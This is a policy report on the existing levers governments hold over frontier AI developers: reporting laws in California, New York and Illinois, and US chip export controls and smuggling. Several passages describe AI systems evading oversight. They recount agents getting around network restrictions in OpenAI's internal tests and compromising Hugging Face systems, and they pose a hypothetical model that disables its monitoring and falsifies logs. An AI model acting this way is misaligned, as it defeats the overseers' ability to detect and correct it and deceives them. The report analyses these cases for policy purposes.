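# How much control governments already have over frontier AI developers without a treaty

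## What it means for a state to control an AI developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Only a handful qualify, most of them American, and no treaty governs any of them. In September 2026 the heads of several of these companies agreed in public that capabilities were improving too fast, but said that none of them could slow down alone. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) starts from this difficulty and examines who could stop a developer at all. A government might restrain the companies on its own soil, but it also has to consider rival governments, so discussion soon turns to international agreement.

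Governments can already influence AI developers without a treaty. They license exports, screen investors, choose whether to buy AI systems, demand reports, and contact companies informally. How much control this gives them depends on how control is defined.

### The companies and what they depend on

A model at the frontier in 2024 is ordinary in 2026, which makes it hard to define a frontier model in a statute. Lawmakers have mostly settled on a compute threshold, so that a rule applies to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the initial training, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. A company becomes a frontier developer under the law once it has trained, or begun to train, such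 a model. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million is classed as "large" and has more duties. The threshold is an indirect measure of what a model can do, since it counts only the computation used in training.

Computation is also a fair guide to which companies lead. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much of it five top developers were using at the end of 2025. The figures below are in units of one Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip.

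| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The order by capability is a little different. According to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped Epoch's index of model capabilities in November 2026. The same two models led on GDPx, a set of 206 very hard professional tasks from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3%, Fable 5.2 16.4% and Google's best model 10.9% (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

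The other serious group of developers is in China and includes Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. By Epoch AI's count, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps of four to fourteen months.

All these companies depend on outside suppliers, and a government can put pressure on a developer through any of them, starting with those that provide chips and data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, whose own AI arm competes with it. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A government that wanted to cut off a developer's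 computing power could therefore send the order to the cloud provider instead of the developer. The equipment is also hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. OpenAI's computers drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, roughly the consumption of 1.5 million American homes.

Frontier developers also need large amounts of money. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it reported revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Was this the AI election?*, 2026). A net loss need not match cash spent, but a company with accounts like these plainly relies on investors. Its computing agreements alone may commit it to as much as $517 billion, according to an estimate by the news outlet The Information, cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues. Chinese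 developers are in a similar position on a smaller scale and have been turning to public markets to pay for computing power, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Models Are Winning Users With Lower Prices* (2026).

Developers also depend on their researchers and customers. Researchers can resign and speak publicly. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". OpenAI serves around one billion people, and in 2025 it used about half its computing to serve them and the rest for research and training. Some customers are governments, which gives those states leverage over developers without a new law.

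A lever is any legal, financial or informal means a government can use to change what a developer does. Its effect depends a good deal on when the government uses it.

### From training to public release

A model passes through up to four stages: training, internal use, limited release and public release. In training, the developer's computers adjust an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. A state that intervenes during training can prevent a dangerous model from existing, but it has to guess what the model will be able to do. California nearly intervened at this stage with SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to have safety protocols, cybersecurity and a means of full shutdown in place before training began. Its successor, SB 53, dropped those duties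 and applies mainly at release.

Next, the developer's own staff and software use the model, and outsiders see very little of this. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer on the subject, says throughout that it had to work around a large gap in public information. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that important things already happen during internal use. Companies use their most capable systems to speed up their own research, so internal choices determine which products exist later, and how soon. The argument has since grown stronger. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes how, by November 2026, a report had suggested that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's development work, and OpenAI had published similar though less alarming evidence.

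Internal use can also do harm directly. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got around network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests, and compromised parts of the systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A government that monitored only product launches would have had no launch to examine.

In a limited release, selected outsiders get the model first. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on September 30, 2026 and to the public on October 13, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Thirteen days gives officials little time to find a problem, persuade others to act and issue an order. Some limited releases never widen. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable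 has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Where access works like this, a government can try to influence who gets access as well as whether the model is released.

Most leading American developers keep their models' weights on computers they control and sell access, so they can later change or withdraw a model. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A state can then punish the developer and forbid people to use the copies, but it cannot get them back, so the power to halt an open-weight release is useful only before the weights are published. By Epoch AI's measure, open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models on average from January 2026. Mantell and Stewart report a later measure that puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

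### Knowing, stopping, directing and owning

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. Someone must also be accountable for failing to use that capacity. They observe that different parties now hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and that no structure connects them.

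Their definition is about the power to say no, which is probably the right place to begin for questions of safety. But governments also want AI developers to provide tools for their armed forces, tax revenue, and an edge over rival states. It therefore helps to separate four kinds of state control: the power to know what a developer does, to stop it, to direct it, and to own it.

Part of controlling an AI developer is being able to find out, in time to act, which models exist, what they can do and what has gone wrong with them. A government can rely on the company's reports or send its own staff to test the models. A company can report only what it has noticed, so government tests might find problems that its reports miss.

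A state stops an AI developer when it prevents or ends one of the developer's activities, such as a training run, a launch, a sale to a foreign customer, or access to a model already in use. Stopping can be partial. For example, a ban on foreign sales still allows domestic ones.

A state directs a developer when it makes the developer do something it would not otherwise have done, such as adding a safeguard or filling the state's orders before other customers'. Directing can overlap with stopping. An order not to release a model until the developer removes its knowledge of nerve agents is formally a prohibition, but in practice it tells the engineers what to change.

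Ownership means holding part or all of the company, or of the assets it runs on. How much power this gives a state depends on the terms. A state that holds a tenth of the shares without a board seat receives dividends but has hardly any say in how the company is run. A single special share with a veto gives it far more influence, even though the share pays almost nothing.

A government can also get most of what ownership offers without buying a company. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a US government project that takes up so much of the necessary computing power that nobody else can train a frontier model. The result could be much the same as nationalisation, even though private training would remain legal and companies would stay in private hands. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a public-private partnership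 among the United States and its allies that would get the most advanced chips first and gradually absorb private developers. It accepts that this could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one, and that the partnership would be more bureaucratic than the market. Both works describe possible futures, but they show how one kind of control can lead to another.

A government can have one kind of control over an AI developer without having the others. It can have the power to ban a model it knows almost nothing about, know a model in detail but have no legal means of stopping it, or hold shares in a company and learn of its plans only from news reports. People who give confident answers about whether the state controls the industry are therefore often talking about different kinds of control.

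It also matters which state has control. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats frontier AI as a strategic asset that the developer's home government controls and that countries without developers only depend on. On that view, the US government's control over OpenAI and Anthropic also gives it power over everyone who uses their models, since it could withdraw access.

### Authority, capacity and use

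A government can have legal authority over an AI developer without being able to use it in time. Suppose a country's law allows a minister to halt the release of any AI model that threatens public safety. If a developer publishes a new model's weights and the minister first learns of it from the evening news, thousands of people may already have copies, and it is too late to halt the release.

Suppose the government learns from this, hires people who can test models, and requires developers to hand over each new model thirty days before launch. The minister now has the capacity to act as well as the authority, but doesn't halt a release in the next five years. We can't infer the reason from that alone. The power may have no practical effect because ministers dare not offend a company the economy depends on. Perhaps no model deserved halting. Or developers, knowing what the minister could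 do, may have fixed their models before handing them over, in which case the power influenced them without being used.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop that nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". They would accept a test under independent observation in place of real use, which seems reasonable, since few people would want a government to shut down a harmless model just to show that it can. They think the number of decisions that changed after somebody challenged them, before a stop became necessary, is more informative than the number of stops. That number is hard for outsiders to find out, so when governments and developers deal with each other in private, considerable uncertainty will remain about how much influence governments really have.

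Capacity is the easiest of these to overestimate. In the OpenAI incident, the company's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, even though they had full authority to inspect their own systems and shut them down. An agency that depended on OpenAI's reports could hardly have been quicker. Legal deadlines add further delay. California gives developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. If a less urgent incident had come to light on the first day of Gemini 4 Argon's limited release, a report within the fifteen-day deadline could have arrived two days after the model went public.

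Conversely, governments sometimes get their way with little or no clear authority. An official calls a chief executive and mentions a contract or an investigation, and the company reconsiders. There is no order for a court to review. Assessing each lever therefore means asking what the law allows, whether officials could use it in the time available, and whether they ever have. The US export order of June 2026, which ended in a shutdown, matters so much because it is a case where officials did use one.

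### What a treaty would add

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever the document is called. A state becomes bound by consenting, often through a formal act called ratification. Companies such as OpenAI cannot be parties, so a treaty that limited training runs would oblige the United States, which would then have to bind OpenAI through American law. This makes the methods of arms control hard to apply to AI. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites, each government was opening its own property. Private companies own most of the data centres that train frontier models, so verification, meaning checks that another state and the companies in it are keeping to an agreement, would require each government to have power over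 those companies first.

A treaty might therefore either shift control or formalise it. Shifting control would let governments make developers do things that no government can make them do today. Formalising it would write existing powers into a binding agreement without changing who can make whom do what, but could still affect whether governments use those powers. For example, a government that could already halt a training run may decline to do so for fear that a rival government will let its own companies carry on, and a binding promise from the rival could remove that reason for holding back. This would change relations among states without making companies any more subject to their governments.

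Which of these a treaty would do depends on what governments can already find out, stop, direct and own, at which stage they can do so, and whether they could do it in time.

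## Duties to report to the government

The simplest way for a government to learn what happens inside an AI developer is to require the company to report it. The United States imposed a national reporting duty in October 2023 and dropped it in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own, though as of December 2026 only California's is in force.

### The federal duty, 2023 to 2025

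President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The term covers large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. Nobody can be sure before training whether a model will pose such a threat, so the order used a compute threshold. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

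A company over the threshold had to disclose what training it was doing or planning, who held the model weights, and how it protected the training and the weights. It also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find a system's flaws. These included results from any tests of whether the model could help someone obtain biological weapons, find and exploit weaknesses in software, or copy itself.

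Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre. At full capacity, such a cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days, so the government would have had a list of the places where a company could train a frontier model.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Commerce explained the connection to AI in a proposed rule, the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It said that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI models, so the government needed to know who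 was building the models and how reliable and secure they were. The government also had to prepare for enemies who used them. This argument works well for AI in weapons but less well for whether a commercial chatbot can copy itself, and a company might have contested the duty on that ground.

Commerce sent its first mandatory survey to developers on January 26, 2024. The rule proposed that September would have required companies to report every quarter on any training run or cluster above the thresholds that they planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. A notice due on April 15 would have covered plans up to October 15, so officials could have known about a training run months before it began. The burden looks light, since Commerce estimated that between zero and fifteen companies were over the thresholds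 and that the rule would add 5,000 hours of work a year across all of them.

The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to its 2024 entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 along with many of Biden's other orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This ended the national reporting duty after less than fifteen months, without a vote in Congress. A final rule would probably have taken longer to undo. The rescission did not repeal the Defense Production Act, so a later president could try to restore the duty by another order under that act, and the next president could remove it again. Trump's 2026 order on advanced models relies on voluntary review.

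### What the three states require

State laws are harder to remove because a legislature has to repeal them or a higher law has to override them. The three on frontier AI are very similar. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) all use thresholds of 10²⁶ training operations and, for heavier duties, $500 million in revenue.

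Every covered developer has to report a "critical safety incident", which the three laws define in almost the same words. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.
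- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

The first three apply only after harm has happened. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the best American model and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident in any of the three states. That seems like a serious gap. Executive Order 14110 at least required companies to describe how they protected their weights.

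| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from having grounds for a reasonable belief | 72 hours from having grounds for a reasonable belief |
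| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $3 million |

Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* is the source for the Illinois penalty. In California and New York, only large developers face these fines. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that trains a model above the threshold must still report incidents, but neither state can fine it under these provisions for failing to do so.

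Large developers also have to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are a state government's main source of information about a model before its release. Large developers must also publish a safety framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and, when they release a model, a summary of their assessments' findings. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A company has to explain whether and how it manages the risks, so an honest description of a poor method would satisfy the duty to disclose.

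New York goes further in some respects. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which names the company's main owners and people officials can contact. This requirement is weaker than a licence, because the act gives the office no grounds to refuse a properly completed statement. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The office's power to write further reporting rules may matter more in the long run, because New York could ask for new kinds of information without passing another law.

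Illinois is the first state to require audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has followed its framework and the law's other transparency rules. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the state receives a redacted copy. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of talks and heavy influence from industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The technology industry also fought the Illinois bill hard, but Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies the bill would affect most, did not join the opposition.

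### The federal attempt to override state laws

The Trump administration wants one national AI policy in place of state laws. In Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025 (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025), Trump objected that state laws sometimes regulate business beyond the state's borders, and that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false answers.

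An executive order binds federal agencies, but it cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports the position of EPIC, a privacy group that has opposed federal moves against these laws. EPIC's claim about the president is well founded. Its claim about agencies is less certain, because a regulation made under an act of Congress can displace state law. The dispute would then be over whether Congress had given any agency that power over AI.

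Six months after Trump's order, states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year block on state laws about AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The block might well have suspended much of what California, New York and Illinois require, but Congress has not passed it, so the state laws remain in force for now. In early December a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate were still arguing over whether federal law should take over, as Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead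 on AI Regulation* (2026).

California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The contract exception could be important because frontier developers sell to the federal government and can sign new contracts with it without consulting California.

### A dangerous test in January 2027

Suppose a large developer with staff in all three states is trying out an unreleased model on its own programming work. At nine o'clock on Monday, January 11, 2027, engineers discover that over the weekend the model switched off part of the software that monitors it and wrote false log entries to hide this.

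Whether the company must file an incident report depends first on what the model was doing at the time. No state requires a report if the engineers had set up the weekend's work to test whether the model would deceive them. This exception is reasonable because a company that had to report every successful safety test might run fewer of them. But a state might then first learn of the behaviour from a quarterly summary, or when the company releases the model.

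Here the model was doing ordinary programming, so the exception doesn't apply. The company must decide whether the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If it decides on Monday morning that the risk is higher, it must report to New York's office and both Illinois authorities by 9 a.m. on Thursday, January 14. It has until January 26 to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the model had also obtained access to a hospital's equipment, for example, so that people might die, the company would have to alert the police or another suitable authority by Tuesday morning. No general federal law requires the company to tell the federal government, although the states may pass the reports on. The EU AI Act may add duties if the company does business in Europe.

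The company might also decide that the risk has not materially increased, and report nothing. The states would then depend on its staff to report the danger. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about company activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public.

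The states also differ on when the reporting period starts. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI, for example, took about two months to understand the traffic it had seen from its agents, and a company in that position could date its discovery to the end of those two months. In New York and Illinois, the period starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so officials there could argue for an earlier date. However, it is doubtful that the OpenAI case was a critical safety incident. No deaths or injuries are known, so it would count only if the damage exceeded $1 billion or if getting around network restrictions amounted to deceiving the developer.

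### After the report arrives

California's Office of Emergency Services must review each incident report and may send it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. SB 53 does not let the office order the developer to switch the model off, delay a release or stop training. New York's and Illinois's reporting provisions don't grant this power either. The public learns little because incident reports are exempt from public-records laws. California's first annual summary of incidents, with the companies' names removed, is due on January 1, 2027.

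The fines are for failing to report or publish, making false or misleading statements, and breaking the company's own safety framework. The last comes closest to a power to stop a developer. If a developer has promised in its framework not to release a model that can help build a biological weapon, and releases one anyway, California can sue. But the developer wrote the promise and can change it, so long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A $1 million fine is also small for a company like OpenAI, which plans to spend about that much on computing every ten minutes in 2026.

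An official who reads a report and wants to halt the model therefore needs authority from another law. In June 2026, federal officials relied on export controls for that authority.

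## Export controls on chips

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US government restrict exports for national security and foreign policy reasons. Under the act, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the Export Administration Regulations, which list controlled goods, software and technology, along with the countries, buyers and uses for which an exporter needs a licence. BIS can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, and anyone who deliberately exports without a required licence risks up to 20 years in prison. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that exporters generally cannot supply without a licence.

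BIS can change its rules faster than most regulators can. Federal agencies normally publish a proposal and wait for comments, but Commerce used the 2018 act to skip this step when it tightened the chip rules in November 2026, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule became public on November 16 and took effect three days later.

### How US law reaches factories abroad

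Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them. Chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China never enter the United States, but BIS can still control them under the foreign direct product rule, which extends US regulations to foreign-made goods if certain American technology, software or factory equipment went into producing them. Almost every factory that can make advanced chips uses American machines and design software. TSMC therefore needs US permission to send an advanced AI chip to China, even if a Chinese company designed it. A chipmaker that ignored the rule would risk losing the machines, parts and maintenance it needs.

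Export controls on chips give the United States leverage even over developers that have never done business there, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips and China cannot yet make enough good ones. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argues that the United States and its allies still control the chokepoints that will determine whether China can lead in AI, but have not fully used them.

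The meaning of "export" left one gap in the controls, and for years Chinese companies could generally rent chips that they could not legally buy. A Chinese developer that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia over the internet doesn't receive any chips. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS took the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

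### The tightening rounds, 2022 to 2025

The US Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted AI chips by their performance in October 2022. A chip needed an export licence only if it exceeded limits on both its calculating speed and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia kept selling to China by making two versions with slower data exchange, the A800 and H800.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended those sales a year later by judging chips mainly on "total processing performance", which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, and chips scoring 4,800 or more faced the tightest controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored just under 2,400 and stayed within the rules. It was the second time Nvidia had built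 a chip to fit under the bureau's limits.

Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply the chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the chips are going (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security targeted China's own chip industry. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* brought more foreign-made chipmaking equipment under American control, and the same package restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

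The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was much more ambitious. Published in the last week of the Biden administration, it required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere in the world. Eighteen close partners got easy terms, most other countries faced limits on the computing power they could buy, and China remained largely shut out. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted security conditions.

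The rule also put model weights under export control for the first time. A company would have needed a licence to send most countries the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Published weights were exempt. This part of the rule mattered most for American developers because it would have given the US government some control over which foreign data centres could run their best models.

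Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025, before most of the rule's requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, which also ended the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Until then, exporters could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied.

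### Sales to China for a share of the revenue

The Trump administration also began to trade chip licences for money. It required a licence for Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, then relented in July. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, with the government taking 25%. Nvidia welcomed the decision, while Democrats and China hardliners denounced it, according to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026). On the same day, the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) announced the seizure of more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash from a smuggling network.

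These deals are legally awkward because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 act forbids fees for licence applications. For the H200, the government got around this by collecting its 25% as an import tariff when chips from Taiwan enter the United States for testing on their way to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into the regulations in January. BIS now reviews license applications case by case, whereas it previously presumed it would refuse them. The rule limits shipments of a chip to China to half the amount shipped to American customers, and it requires the buyer to screen its users to keep out unauthorised parties.

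Few of these chips have arrived. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. Beijing's efforts to do without American chips are probably part of the reason.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

In August 2026, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to map how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips overseas, according to Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026). In November, BIS issued a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), but BIS has to administer it.

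An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a combined processing score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s, which is very few by frontier standards. A data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence if it later takes on such customers. Data centres that had such customers before the rule have until February 17, 2027 to get one. Chinese shops and social networks can still rent chips for their recommendation systems.

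Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

The rule licenses the chips according to who will use them, so BIS does not have to treat renting them as an export. This may be legally safer. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give BIS explicit power over remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that it lacks that power now. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House has passed the bill or something close to it.

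Suppliers reacted quickly. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for related data centres. They also point out that the controls still let Chinese companies build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

### How much computing power China has

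Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled and rented chips and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, compared with roughly 20 million worldwide.

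Smuggling is the hardest part to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts the chips that, according to indictments and news reports, had gone missing or left legitimate supply chains. It finds nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, then scales this figure up, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of the traffic. It also estimates the total separately from the number of sellers on China's grey market and the volume each one handles. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents, about a third of China's total. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, largely because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

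Trade records also suggest that chips are being smuggled into China. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, 2026) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Nanos and colleagues put the total much higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, over three-quarters of the power all of OpenAI's computers drew at the end of 2025.

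Weak enforcement accounts for some of this. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. Grunewald reports that when Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said that it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. BIS could have put Megaspeed on the Entity List while it investigated, but Commerce reportedly stalled for months, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026). Commerce acted on November 23, 2026, after the press exposed a relationship between a Megaspeed executive and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

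Renting chips may eventually matter more than smuggling them. Before the November rule, the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese companies would have remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027 (cited in ServerNews, *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, 2026). Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

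China's domestic chip production is growing from a low base. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by March 2026. Each has about three-quarters of the performance of Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 have two and a half times the H100's performance. Cottier and Bye estimate from satellite images of cooling equipment that Huawei's flagship data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and projects that this share will fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

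The gap between American and Chinese models is much narrower, averaging seven months since 2023. In the newsletter *AI*, the commentator Parekh (2026) puts the American lead at nine months in November 2026, up from a range of three to six months. Parekh thinks China stayed this close partly by smuggling and renting chips, and partly by training its models on the outputs of American ones, which chip controls don't prevent.

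### Whether the controls slow China or help Huawei

*AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (Axios, 2026) reports that some China experts see the smuggling as evidence that the controls work. They argue that nobody would need to smuggle Nvidia's chips on this scale if China had comparable ones. This argument is persuasive about the quality and supply of Chinese chips. It is weaker evidence of how far the controls have delayed Chinese models, because we can't observe how those models would have developed without the controls.

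Huang and others reply that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American technology. CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* made a similar case against restricting cloud access, and added that the United States would no longer see what Chinese developers were doing. The prediction about self-reliance has some support, since analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips to take over most of the home market. But that market is short of chips, so even a 90% share may be a small number of chips. The chip controls give Huawei customers, but separate restrictions on memory and chipmaking equipment make it harder for Huawei to supply them.

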